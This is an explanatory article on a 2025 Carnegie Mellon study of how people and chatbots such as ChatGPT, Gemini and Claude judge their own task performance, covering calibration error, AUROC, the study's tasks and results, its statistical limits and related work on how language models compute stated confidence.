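# Confidence after poor performance in language models and people: the Carnegie Mellon study of 2025 and later tests

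## How the study measured confidence before and after a task

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, by Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, compared how well people and chatbots judge their own performance. After finishing a task, people usually lowered their estimate of how many items they had got right, while most of the chatbots kept their estimate or raised it, in one case after getting almost everything wrong. The paper, published in the psychology journal *Memory & Cognition* in July 2025, reports five studies that four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran between late 2023 and March 2025. The chatbots were versions of ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Claude (Anthropic), which all run on large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations.

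In one task, guessing what a sketch depicts, people's overconfidence fell so little that the drop could be due to chance. An earlier poster on the first three tasks, Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie's *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (2024), reported p = .36 for this drop, meaning that a difference at least that large would turn up about a third of the time if nothing had really changed. A lower estimate is also not always more accurate. Someone who expects 12 correct answers, gets 11 and afterwards guesses 9 has become both less confident and less accurate, so changes in confidence and changes in accuracy need separate measures.

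### Confidence and its accuracy

Metacognition means monitoring and judging one's own thinking. One product of it is a confidence judgment, a person's or model's assessment of its own chance of being right. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that an LLM can express this judgment in words ("I'm not sure") or as a number ("I'm 70% sure"). Cash and colleagues asked for numbers at two levels. Item confidence is the stated probability that a particular answer is correct. The overall estimate is an estimate of the total number of correct answers, made before the task (the before-task estimate) or after it (the after-task estimate). Cash and colleagues call these estimates "prospective" and "retrospective".

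Overconfidence is the estimated score minus the actual score when the result is positive, and a negative result is underconfidence. Averaging this difference over a group can hide individual errors, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. For example, if two people each get 10 items right, and one guesses 15 while the other guesses 5, their mean overconfidence is 0 even though each was off by 5. Calibration error avoids this problem by averaging the absolute difference between each person's estimate and score, which gives 5 for these two people.

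When Cash and colleagues had people predict football games and estimate their own scores, the group's average estimate differed from its average score by about 2 percentage points, but individuals' estimates were off by an average of nearly 16.

Calibration in this sense concerns totals. Computer scientists more often measure it on single answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example that about 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other, so its calibration on single answers does not establish how good its after-task estimate will be.

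Neither version captures whether confidence is higher on the right answers than on the wrong ones. For that, Cash and colleagues used AUROC. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, define it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Take four answers:

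- two correct ones, with confidence of 90% and 60%
- two wrong ones, with confidence of 70% and 50%

Two correct answers with confidence of 90 and 60 and two wrong answers with confidence of 70 and 50 can be paired in four ways, each matching a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 60 against 70, so AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Random confidence would produce 0.5. A perfect score is 1, and 0 means that every wrong answer had higher confidence than every correct one.

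AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Fleming and Lau (2014) describe how to compute it in *How to measure metacognition*. Researchers take each confidence level in turn as a cutoff and work out the share of correct answers at or above it (the hit rate) and the share of wrong answers at or above it (the false-alarm rate). They plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each cutoff, and the AUROC is the area under the line through these points. In the example, cutoffs of 90, 70, 60 and 50 give hit rates of 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 1, and false-alarm rates of 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. The area is again 0.75.

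AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. Subtracting 40 points from all four leaves AUROC at 0.75 but lowers average confidence from 67.5% to 27.5%, for someone who got half the answers right. Confidence can therefore separate right from wrong answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated, as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out.

AUROC depends on how hard the questions are, which is a weakness for two of the five tasks. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who is purely guessing between two options. Half the answers will be correct by luck, and the person cannot tell which ones. People scored close to 50% on both of the study's two-option quizzes, so an AUROC near 0.5 is roughly what one should expect there and is only weak evidence that they monitor themselves badly.

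Cash and colleagues computed AUROC both by pooling all of a group's answers and by calculating it for each participant and averaging the results. They relied mainly on the pooled figure because each participant answered too few items for a stable individual one. AUROC can't be calculated for a participant with no correct answers, since there are no pairs of correct and incorrect answers to compare. This excluded 11 of Gemini's 30 runs from the individual-level analysis of the sketch task.

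### The five tasks

The researchers recruited the human participants, all Americans, through Prolific, an online platform for paid research volunteers. Participants earned a cent or two for each correct answer and five or ten cents for an accurate overall estimate, which gave them at least a small reason to estimate honestly. The researchers registered their plans in advance for every study except the first.

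| Task | When the chatbots ran | People | Chatbots, as the paper labels them | Runs of each | Items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NFL games | Tuesdays, weeks 9–18 of the 2023–24 season | 502 | ChatGPT-3.5, Bard | 9 and 10 | 12–16 a week |
| Oscars | 9 March 2024 | 106 | ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 15 | 9 |
| Sketches | 16 May–4 June 2024 | 164 | ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30 | 20 |
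| Hard trivia | 17 January–11 February 2025 | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 100 | 22 |
| One university's data | 1–25 March 2025 | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 100 | 30 |

Each week in the first study, a new group of about 50 people predicted the winner of every upcoming National Football League (NFL) game. They saw where each game would take place, the teams' records and their earlier results. ChatGPT and Bard (now called Gemini) received the past results as a spreadsheet and made one set of predictions a week. ChatGPT failed to read the spreadsheet in week 18, so the study has nine runs for ChatGPT and ten for Bard.

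The Oscar study took place the day before the 2024 ceremony. Participants picked a winner from five nominees in each of nine categories, with a plot summary, review scores and box-office revenue to help them.

In both prediction studies, participants rated their confidence in each prediction, then gave a single overall estimate after the last prediction but before the games or the ceremony. They gave no earlier overall estimate, so only the three later studies can show whether confidence rose or fell. Cash and colleagues added a before-task estimate in the sketch study to measure this change, because earlier research had found that people often judge their performance more accurately after a task than before it.

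The sketch study was a version of Pictionary. Five amateur artists each drew the same 25 words, with 20 seconds per drawing, and each participant saw one artist's drawings. Participants had to name what they saw instead of choosing from a list, so lucky guesses were rare and a very low score was possible. On the later quizzes, each question had two options, so guessing at random would get about half the answers right.

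The trivia questions were about obscure details of familiar subjects. One was whether more or fewer than 75 of the 522 Major League Baseball players who hit at least one home run in 2024 hit exactly one. The correct answer was fewer, because 69 did. To work this out, a participant would have to find the full table of players, sort it and count.

For the last study, the researchers used data that was not online and came from an unnamed "mid-sized private university in the Midwest". Ten questions compared the grade averages of its sports teams, ten compared students' ratings of groups of courses, and ten concerned the most expensive items in its bookstore. University officials supplied the grades and ratings, and a research assistant collected the prices by hand.

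The questions were meant to have answers that a search engine couldn't find, because a test of self-judgment needs questions that participants will sometimes get wrong. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's announcement of the study for Carnegie Mellon, quotes Daniel Oppenheimer's example of a chatbot asked for the population of London. The chatbot searches the web, answers correctly and justifiably reports full confidence.

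The tasks involve different kinds of uncertainty. Psychologists call uncertainty about a game that hasn't been played aleatory, because there is no result to know yet. A sketch or trivia question has an answer that the participant may not know, so the uncertainty is epistemic. The three studies with two overall estimates all mainly involved epistemic uncertainty, so the evidence on changing confidence comes from questions of knowledge and recognition, not from forecasting.

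### One session of the sketch task

A session went as follows, for people and chatbots alike:

1. **Practice.** The participant guessed what five sketches showed and learned the correct answers. People had 15 seconds per sketch.
2. **Before-task estimate.** The participant predicted how many of the next 20 sketches it would get right.
3. **Main round.** The participant guessed at 20 more sketches by the same artist and gave an item confidence for each guess, from 0% ("No Chance") to 100% ("Guaranteed"). No correct answers appeared.
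4. **After-task estimate.** The participant stated how many of the 20 it thought it had got right.

The trivia study had the same structure, with three practice questions and 22 in the main round. The university study had one practice question for each of its three topics. Participants then made all three before-task estimates, and gave an after-task estimate after each round of ten questions. The main analysis added the three topics together.

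Outcome feedback, meaning information on whether an answer was right, was thus part of the practice only. Neither the people nor the chatbots learned any result from the main round before giving the after-task estimate, though summaries of the finding can sound as if the chatbots had seen their bad scores and ignored them. The study therefore tests whether a person or a model notices a poor performance from the attempt alone. People can draw on how hard the guessing felt. In the Psychonomic Society's *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a podcast interview with two of the researchers, Oppenheimer describes a player who had no idea about the third sketch, found the seventeenth really simple, and revises the estimate accordingly.

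Participants also had some evidence for their before-task estimate, because they had already seen five sketches in the same style and learned how their guesses had turned out. Five is a small sample, but a participant who missed all five had good reason to expect a low score. The study therefore compares an estimate made after a few attempts with known results to one made after many more attempts with unknown results.

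### How the researchers ran the chatbots

Cash and colleagues typed or uploaded everything by hand into the ordinary chat window and left all settings at their defaults, because they wanted to test the chatbots as people normally use them. One of those settings is temperature. Raising it would have made a model's answers vary more from one run to the next.

Repeated runs of a chatbot are not independent in the way that different people are. A hundred sessions with ChatGPT are more like a hundred interviews with one person than interviews with a hundred people. This similarity between runs shows in the university task, where ChatGPT's before-task estimates were too high by 6.39 questions on average and its calibration error was also 6.39. The two figures can match only if practically no run guessed too low. People's estimates were too high by about 2.5 on average, but their calibration error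 was 4.84 because many individuals guessed too low. Statistical tests that count each run as a separate participant will tend to overstate how much the researchers learned about a chatbot, and the 100 runs cover only one model on one set of questions.

There is also some doubt about which models they were. Cash and colleagues report that they used the most advanced version open to nonpaying users at the time, but some of their labels fit awkwardly with the companies' own announcements:

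- **Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Oscars).** Hsiao (2024), in *Bard becomes Gemini*, introduced this model on 8 February 2024 as part of a plan costing $19.99 a month. The plan began with a free two-month trial, which would have covered the runs of 9 March and may be the explanation.
- **ChatGPT-4 (sketches).** OpenAI's *Spring Update* (2024) introduced GPT-4o and opened more of ChatGPT to free users on 13 May, three days before these runs began. The label could well refer to GPT-4o.
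- **Gemini 1.5 Flash (sketches).** Subramanya (2024), in *Gemini's big upgrade*, announced the free app's move to this model on 25 July, seven weeks after the last sketch run.

The Gemini label matters most because the sketch task produced the paper's most striking result. It is safer to attribute that result to the Gemini chatbot of May and June 2024 than to 1.5 Flash in particular.

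## What people and each chatbot did

In three of the five studies, participants estimated their total before and after the task. The table gives the averages as numbers of items and uses Cash and colleagues' labels for the chatbots. The last two columns are calibration errors.

| Task | Who | Score | Before-task estimate | After-task estimate | Error before | Error after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
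| Sketches (20) | People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 | 1.47 | 3.67 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 | 9.10 | 13.47 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 | 3.51 | 3.72 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 | 3.39 | 3.42 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 | 4.94 | 6.65 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 | 2.15 | 1.44 |
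| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 | 2.50 | 2.07 |
| University (30) | People | 15.45 | 17.96 | 16.72 | 4.84 | 4.28 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 | 6.39 | 6.62 |
| | Gemini Flash 2.0 | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 | 1.57 | 3.58 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 | 1.08 | 1.50 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 | 3.98 | 3.64 |

The mean estimate rose in eight of the ten chatbot rows and fell in two, both for Haiku 3.5. ChatGPT-4o's rise on trivia was only 0.07 of a question, which is practically no change.

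Calibration error fell in three rows (Haiku twice and Sonnet 3.5 on trivia), did not change significantly in one (ChatGPT-4o on trivia) and grew in six. The paper prints the same test result for ChatGPT and Gemini on the university questions, presumably a copying error, so the means are the better guide there.

### The sketch task

The clearest comparison between a chatbot and people is ChatGPT-4 on the sketches, because their scores differed by only 0.12 of a sketch and their estimates before the task by 0.13. After the task, people's estimate fell by 0.23, while ChatGPT's rose by 2.84. ChatGPT's runs were off by half as much as individual people before the task, but by more than individual people afterwards.

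The same sketches were difficult for ChatGPT and for people. Cash and colleagues averaged accuracy and item confidence for each word, and the correlation between ChatGPT and people was 0.87 for accuracy and 0.88 for confidence, where 1 would be a perfect match. ChatGPT's item confidence also separated right guesses from wrong ones about as well as people's did, with a pooled AUROC of 0.76 against 0.79. So ChatGPT's judgments of single sketches looked much like people's, and they differed only in the estimate of the total.

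Gemini's result is far more extreme. On average, it predicted that it would name 10.03 of the 20 sketches, named fewer than one, and afterwards estimated that it had named 14.40. Its mean overestimate equals its calibration error, so it guessed too high both times in practically every run. Inconsistent marking is unlikely to explain the low score, since the student assistants who marked the guesses agreed on 99.6% of them.

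If the five practice sketches were as hard for Gemini as the later ones, about four runs in five would have missed all five and then been given the correct answers in the chat. Before starting the main round, Gemini still predicted, on average, that it would get half of the next 20 right. The lack of feedback in the main round therefore can't be the whole reason for its overconfidence.

Although Gemini's estimate of its total correct was off by more than 13, it tended to give its few correct guesses higher confidence than its many wrong ones. Its pooled AUROC was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.85), based on only about 28 correct guesses out of 600.

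### Differences between the model families

Converting the estimates to percentages makes the families easier to compare, because the tasks had different numbers of items.

**ChatGPT** estimated its score at 76–80% after every task, but its actual scores ranged from 54% to 63%. On the sketches, its estimate rose sharply to reach that level. On the two quizzes, ChatGPT-4o's estimate started at that level and stayed there, so "became more confident" describes the sketch result well but not the quiz results.

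**Gemini** raised its estimate all three times, by 4.37, 1.71 and 2.49 items. Its after-task estimates were between 67% and 75%, although its scores ranged from 5% to 56%. On the university questions, its before-task error was 1.57, about a third of people's, but it more than doubled by the end.

**Sonnet** was the only chatbot that underestimated its score. On trivia it scored higher than any other group, 16.16 out of 22, but predicted 14.11 beforehand and estimated 15.06 afterwards, which was more accurate. On the university questions its prediction was only slightly too low, so a similar increase afterwards put its estimate above its actual score and made it less accurate.

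Sonnet's estimates were nearly the same on both quizzes, about 64% before and 68% after. It scored 73% on trivia and 64% on the other quiz. A model that always estimated about two-thirds, and slightly more afterwards, would produce the same averages, including the improved accuracy of its trivia estimates. Better calibration after a task is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything from doing it.

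**Haiku** came closest to the human pattern. It lowered its estimate on both quizzes, which brought it closer to its actual score each time. The reduction removed about two-thirds of its overestimate on trivia but only about a seventh on the university questions, where it still estimated 17.48 correct answers when it had 14.10. Its pooled AUROC on trivia was 0.48, about chance, so it showed no ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones there, even though its estimate of the total improved. Cash and colleagues single Haiku out for further study, which seems right, since its estimates fell by only about one question on trivia and half a question on the university quiz.

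### How much people adjusted

People's mean estimate fell in all three studies, while none of the larger chatbots' mean estimates fell in any of them. But people's calibration error fell by a statistically significant amount only on the sketches. The improvement was marginal on the university questions (p = .07), and there was none on trivia.

People's estimates on the sketch task improved more than the small change in the mean suggests. If everyone had lowered their estimate by 0.23, the average error could have fallen by at most 0.23, but it fell by 0.59. Some people must have raised their estimates while others lowered them, often in the right direction, as one would expect if individuals were picking up on how they had done.

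On the trivia quiz, by contrast, people predicted an average score of 11.15 out of 22, close to their actual average of 11.52. Afterwards, their average estimate fell to 9.69, below the 11 expected from guessing. People could not rate their confidence in an answer below 50%, so nobody's ratings for the 22 questions could add up to fewer than 11 expected correct answers. The average estimate after the quiz therefore contradicts the confidence people expressed during it.

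Individual people also estimated their trivia scores less accurately than the group average suggests. Their estimates were off by an average of 3.51 questions before the quiz and 3.72 after it. Judging from the spread of their scores, the average error would have been about 1.8 if everyone had answered "11". Sonnet and Haiku both had significantly smaller errors than people did, before and after the quiz.

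People and chatbots are also hard to compare on trivia because they struggled with different questions. The correlations between people's accuracy and the chatbots' on each question were only 0.05 to 0.21, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 0.50 to 0.71 on the university questions. A quiz that seems very hard to a person may not be especially hard for a model, so the same fall in confidence would not be equally appropriate for both.

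### The press account and the paper

Bittel wrote in Carnegie Mellon's announcement that "only the humans appeared able to adjust expectations" when asked afterwards how they had done. Haiku's two results contradict this. The statement also omits the trivia task, where people adjusted their expectations but gained no accuracy from it.

In the same announcement, Cash gave the example of people who expect 18 correct answers, get 15 and then estimate that they got 16. These numbers are close to the averages for the university questions (17.96, 15.45 and 16.72). The example doesn't fit the other two tasks, where people's estimates barely changed or moved further from their actual scores. Oppenheimer went further on the Psychonomic Society podcast, saying that people's estimates become "much better calibrated". Their average error fell by a fifth on the sketches and by about an eighth on the university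 questions.

Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don't Realize It* added the false claim that Gemini "performed worst yet believed it did best". ChatGPT's after-task estimate of its own score was higher than Gemini's on all three tasks, including the sketches.

The paper's abstract is more careful than the announcement. Cash and colleagues write there that LLMs, "especially ChatGPT and Gemini", often fail to adjust their confidence, but also that people and models were about equally accurate overall. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), a later study of models' estimates on coding tasks, similarly describes the accuracy of the models in the paper as typically comparable to people's or better, and adds that many were more overconfident after a task than before it. Both findings are in the data, but the announcement focused mostly on the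 failure to adjust.

### The football and Oscar predictions

The two prediction studies, which had no before-task estimate, show that the chatbots were not always clearly overconfident once they had finished.

| Task | Who | Correct | Estimate | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NFL games | People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.73 points |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.42 points |
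| | Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.19 points |
| Oscars (9 categories) | People | 3.65 | 4.29 | 1.66 |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 5.20 | 5.83 | 1.30 |
| | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 6.13 | 6.13 | 0.80 |

On football, people were slightly underconfident and Bard was marginally overconfident (p = .051). ChatGPT estimated its success rate at about two-thirds nearly every week, which happened to be almost exactly its average for the season. Its actual results varied much more from week to week, with a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for its estimates.

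People overestimated their Oscars score by 0.64 of a category and ChatGPT by 0.63. The paper counts people as overconfident but ChatGPT as not significantly so, because there were 106 people and only 15 runs of ChatGPT. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few runs to detect overconfidence of this size. The lack of a significant result therefore does not show that a chatbot was well calibrated, though Gemini may have been, since its average estimate matched its average score exactly.

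### The overall tallies

Across all five studies, Cash and colleagues found that the chatbot had lower calibration error than people in 13 of 24 comparisons, about the same in four and higher in seven. They counted before-task and after-task errors as separate comparisons, and two of the 13 differences in the chatbot's favor were only marginally significant.

Results differed greatly between companies. Anthropic's two Claude models beat people in all eight of their comparisons, while ChatGPT and Gemini together won five of 16 and lost seven. The overall result that models were slightly better calibrated than people is therefore an average of one company's consistently good results and two companies' mixed ones.

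The chatbots had significantly higher AUROCs than people in 10 of 28 comparisons and significantly lower ones in four. The other 14 showed no significant difference. The 28 comparisons cover only 14 pairings of a chatbot and a task, each analysed twice. With all answers pooled, the chatbots did better than people in six pairings and worse in none. With individual AUROCs averaged, they did better in four and worse in four.

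Pooling ratings probably puts people at a disadvantage, because they differ more in how they use the confidence scale than runs of the same chatbot do. Suppose one person rates every answer between 50% and 70% and another between 80% and 100%. Each may be good at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones, but in the pooled data the second person's wrong answers rank above the first person's right ones. Consistent with this, people's AUROC was higher under the individual analysis in all five studies, for example 0.62 instead of 0.52 on football.

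Neither people nor chatbots had a high pooled AUROC on the two quizzes. The highest was Sonnet's 0.65 on trivia, but Sonnet fell to 0.52 on the university questions, the same as people. On the Oscars, ChatGPT reached 0.75, while people and Gemini both had 0.58.

### What the statistics can support

Most of the Carnegie Mellon study's significance tests count each run as a participant. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls this practice pseudoreplication and warns that ignoring the grouping of runs by model can understate uncertainty by a factor of three or more. For studies with fewer than five models, Lin recommends treating the results as a description of those models only.

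Repeated runs still have some value. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, allows that fresh sessions may be independent draws from one model's range of possible outputs. A hundred runs can therefore show fairly precisely what ChatGPT-4o would have estimated on these 22 trivia questions in early 2025. But the ten chatbot rows in the first table come from seven labelled versions made by three companies, so the rows behind "eight out of ten" are not independent in the way ten unrelated people would be.

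The similarity between runs also distorts effect sizes. The paper reports overconfidence as *d*, the average overestimate divided by the standard deviation of the individual overestimates. Before the university questions, people overestimated their score by an average of 2.51 questions and Gemini by 1.07. But *d* was higher for Gemini (0.60) than for people (0.45), because Gemini's runs differed from one another much less than people did. The average overestimate in questions is therefore a safer basis for comparing people with models.

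Some of the changes depend on these choices much more than others do. After getting almost every sketch wrong, Gemini raised its estimate by more than four sketches. No reasonable correction would remove a rise that large for that chatbot on those drawings. Haiku's fall of 0.56 on the university questions is much weaker evidence of a general tendency.

Comparisons over time are weaker still, because the models and the tasks changed together. Gemini's before-task error fell from 9.10 out of 20 on the sketches to 1.57 out of 30 on the university questions. Newer software could explain the drop, but so could the switch from recognizing drawings to answering two-option questions in text. The same problem affects Cash and colleagues' suggestion that technological advances had apparently not improved the models' metacognition over the year and a half of testing. To test that, they would have needed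 to give old and new versions of the models the same task.

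## What a model could base its estimate on

Nobody told the people in the sketch task how they had done, yet their estimates became more accurate, so they must have learned something while guessing. To work out what that was, and whether a chatbot has access to it too, Cash and colleagues draw on the work of the psychologist Asher Koriat, who sorted the cues people use to judge their own performance into three kinds. Intrinsic cues are features of the task, such as how hard a type of word is to memorize. Extrinsic cues are the conditions under which someone does the task, such as a word's position in a list, since people recall words from the end better than words from the middle. Mnemonic cues come from the experience of doing the task, such as how easily an answer came to mind.

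Cash and Oppenheimer argued in 2024 that chatbots almost certainly have intrinsic cues, because they can learn from their training text which kinds of question are hard. Chatbots almost certainly lack mnemonic cues, which depend on feelings. It is less clear whether they have extrinsic cues. An item's position in a list may have little effect on a chatbot, but telling it to take its time or reconsider could make a difference. On this missing-cue account, people and chatbots both start from how hard a task looks, but only people learn something more by attempting it.

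### What people learn from an attempt

Experiments support the part of this argument about people, mostly for judgments of single answers. In *But I Was So Sure!* (Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń, 2016), volunteers had 20 seconds to work on each anagram, then briefly saw a possible solution and decided whether it was correct. One group rated their confidence after deciding, another between seeing the word and deciding, and a third before seeing the word.

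In the group that rated their confidence after deciding, each step up the four-point scale multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 1.9. The figure was 1.5 for those who had seen the word but not yet decided, and 1.3 for those who had not seen it. Making the decision therefore seems to add information beyond what is on the screen, though the difference between 1.9 and 1.5 was only just significant (one-sided p = .046).

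Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition about the past and future*, compared people's confidence before and after answering. Their 39 participants judged 200 times which of two circles contained more dots. They rated their confidence after every answer and predicted their success before every fifth one, without feedback. The predictions had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance, as expected given that participants had not yet seen the dots. The later ratings separated right from wrong answers better, and they were higher after quick answers, as one would expect if people used ease as a cue. The later ratings were also better calibrated, but average overconfidence did not fall.

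The closest human experiment to a score estimate comes from Otomo and Kawachi (2026), *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*. In it, 26 people looked for a higher-contrast pattern among six and rated their confidence before or after single trials and blocks of five. A person's confidence reliably rose and fell with their own performance only when they gave the rating afterwards, and the relationship was weaker for blocks than for single trials.

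People also use these cues imperfectly. Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999 that low scorers tend to overrate themselves, even though they too feel themselves struggling with the questions.

### Where the missing-cue account falls short

A chatbot with no cue to a task's difficulty would have no basis for lowering or raising its estimate after a bad round. The missing-cue account can explain why ChatGPT's estimates on the quizzes hardly moved, but not why Gemini's estimate on the sketches rose by more than four.

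Haiku poses the opposite problem, because it lowered its estimate on both quizzes and presumably has no more feelings than the other chatbots. It may not have been monitoring itself at all, since its confidence in individual trivia answers was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. If so, an estimate can fall and become more accurate without mnemonic cues, and the same pattern in people is weaker evidence that they use such cues.

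Cash and colleagues' second argument, which they call highly speculative, is that a feeling of difficulty should help people judge what they know but not who will win next week's game. Chatbots' AUROCs were never significantly lower than people's in the two prediction studies but sometimes were in the three later studies. However, the later studies also used later models, as Cash and colleagues acknowledge. On this argument, people should also have had an advantage in the trivia quiz, which tested knowledge, but three of the four chatbots had significantly higher AUROCs than people and the fourth was about equal.

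### Why hard tasks produce high estimates

Part of the overconfidence has a simpler explanation that also applies to people. Confidence that changes little with difficulty will be too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. In one test, LifeEval, they told a model a person's sex and current age. The model guessed the person's age at death and gave the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the correct probability from US life tables, which let them vary the difficulty without changing the type of question.

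| Margin | Average confidence | True probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The true probability rose by 82 percentage points between the hardest and easiest versions, but confidence rose by only 46. A straight line through the two points gives:

confidence = 29% + 0.56 × true probability

Overconfidence is then 29% minus 0.44 times the true probability. It is largest on the hardest questions, reaches zero when the true probability is about 66%, and becomes underconfidence above that. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is statistical: confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it varies less with difficulty than accuracy does.

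Models differed greatly in how much their confidence fell as difficulty rose. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty, where 0 means that confidence fell as much as accuracy and 1 means that it did not fall at all. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.17, and the six others averaged 0.73. GPT-4o, the model named in the ChatGPT runs on both Carnegie Mellon quizzes, had 0.60. That fits ChatGPT's results on those quizzes, where it estimated almost the same percentage both times although it scored clearly lower on the second.

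The hard-easy effect can explain why a chatbot's estimate is high on a hard task, but not why the estimate rises afterwards, because the task's difficulty hasn't changed. The conversation has changed, since it now contains all of the chatbot's answers and confidence ratings.

### Adding up the item confidences

A chatbot could base its after-task estimate on its confidence ratings for individual answers. The expected number of correct answers is the sum of the probabilities that each one is correct, whether or not the answers are independent, so 20 answers at 70% imply 14 right. An estimate made this way would carry over any error in the ratings without adding a new one. If a chatbot gave 20 guesses an average confidence of 70% but got only 10 right, it would estimate 14 and overestimate its score by 4.

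Adding up item ratings could also explain why an estimate changes in either direction. Before the task, a chatbot has no ratings to add, so it must arrive at its estimate in some other way. Afterwards, the estimate would move up or down to the sum of the ratings. An average item confidence of 72% would produce Gemini's estimate of 14.40 on the sketches, and an average of 62% would produce Haiku's reduced estimate on trivia. Gemini's rise would then reflect its average confidence of 72% in guesses that were nearly all wrong, rather than a separate failure to review the whole task.

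On the trivia quiz, people's average estimate was below the lowest total their ratings allowed, so they did not simply add up their ratings. They may still use earlier ratings in some way. In the dot task, Fleming and colleagues found that people's predictions followed their recent confidence more closely than their recent results.

The chatbots' average estimates on both quizzes were all above the lowest total the rating scale allowed, so they could have come from adding up ratings. If they did, the scale caused some of the overconfidence, because the total for the trivia quiz could not be below 11, and Gemini got fewer than 10 right on average.

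The paper's main text gives no average item confidence, but the supplement lists average confidence for each word and question. To test whether a chatbot simply adds up its item ratings, one could sum these averages over a whole task and compare the total with its after-task estimate. A clear mismatch would rule out simple addition as the full explanation, while a match would support it only weakly, because a chatbot that favors numbers around 75% for everything would also produce a match.

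Data from individual runs would be more informative, since they could show whether runs with higher ratings also ended with higher estimates. The best test would be to change the ratings in the conversation before asking for the total. If the chatbot is adding up the ratings, its estimate should change with them.

### What goes into a stated confidence

If the total depends on item confidences, it also depends on whatever those are based on. Cash and colleagues raise the possibility that LLMs are "merely parroting" confidence judgments from their training text. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated this by examining the internal workings of a model, mainly Gemma 3 27B, which its developer, Google, lets outsiders inspect.

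An LLM processes text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and the numbers the model computes in these layers are called activations. Activations at one token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma a trivia question and its own answer, followed by a line break and then the point where it had to state its confidence. So any information in the activations at the line break was there before Gemma reached that point.

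They then altered activations and measured the effect on stated confidence:

- **Steering.** Adding a pattern typical of high-confidence answers at the line break raised the stated confidence, and a low-confidence pattern lowered it. The same changes one token later had no effect.
- **Restoring.** Replacing the answer's activations with averages reduced confidence to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought some of it back.
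- **Swapping.** Moving the line-break activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same.
- **Blocking.** With a shortened prompt, preventing the final token from drawing on the line break changed the stated confidence in up to 21% of cases. Preventing it from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control condition.

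These results indicate that Gemma evaluates an answer as soon as it has produced it, stores the evaluation and uses it later. The evaluation also contains more information than the probabilities with which Gemma generated the answer. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

This makes it unlikely that the model only repeats common confidence phrases, though its evaluation may still rely on patterns learned from human text. It also weakens the claim that an attempt gives a model no information for judging how it did. A stored evaluation could serve some of the functions of a mnemonic cue without any feeling. But most of the effects were partial, so other processes probably contribute. Kumaran and colleagues found broadly similar results in two other models, but they studied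 only single answers, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether a model combines these stored evaluations when it estimates a total.

Evaluating an answer is also different from knowing one's own abilities. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could solve each question in six benchmarks before letting them try. The models largely agreed about which factual questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said they could solve one.

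Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs to test whether a model that predicted it could answer a question did better on it than one that predicted it couldn't. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average was 0.037 for general-knowledge questions and 0.072 for one of the mathematics benchmarks. Among models of similar overall accuracy, the relationship remained only on that mathematics benchmark. Reasoning models often solved those problems when asked whether they could, and based their reply on the result.

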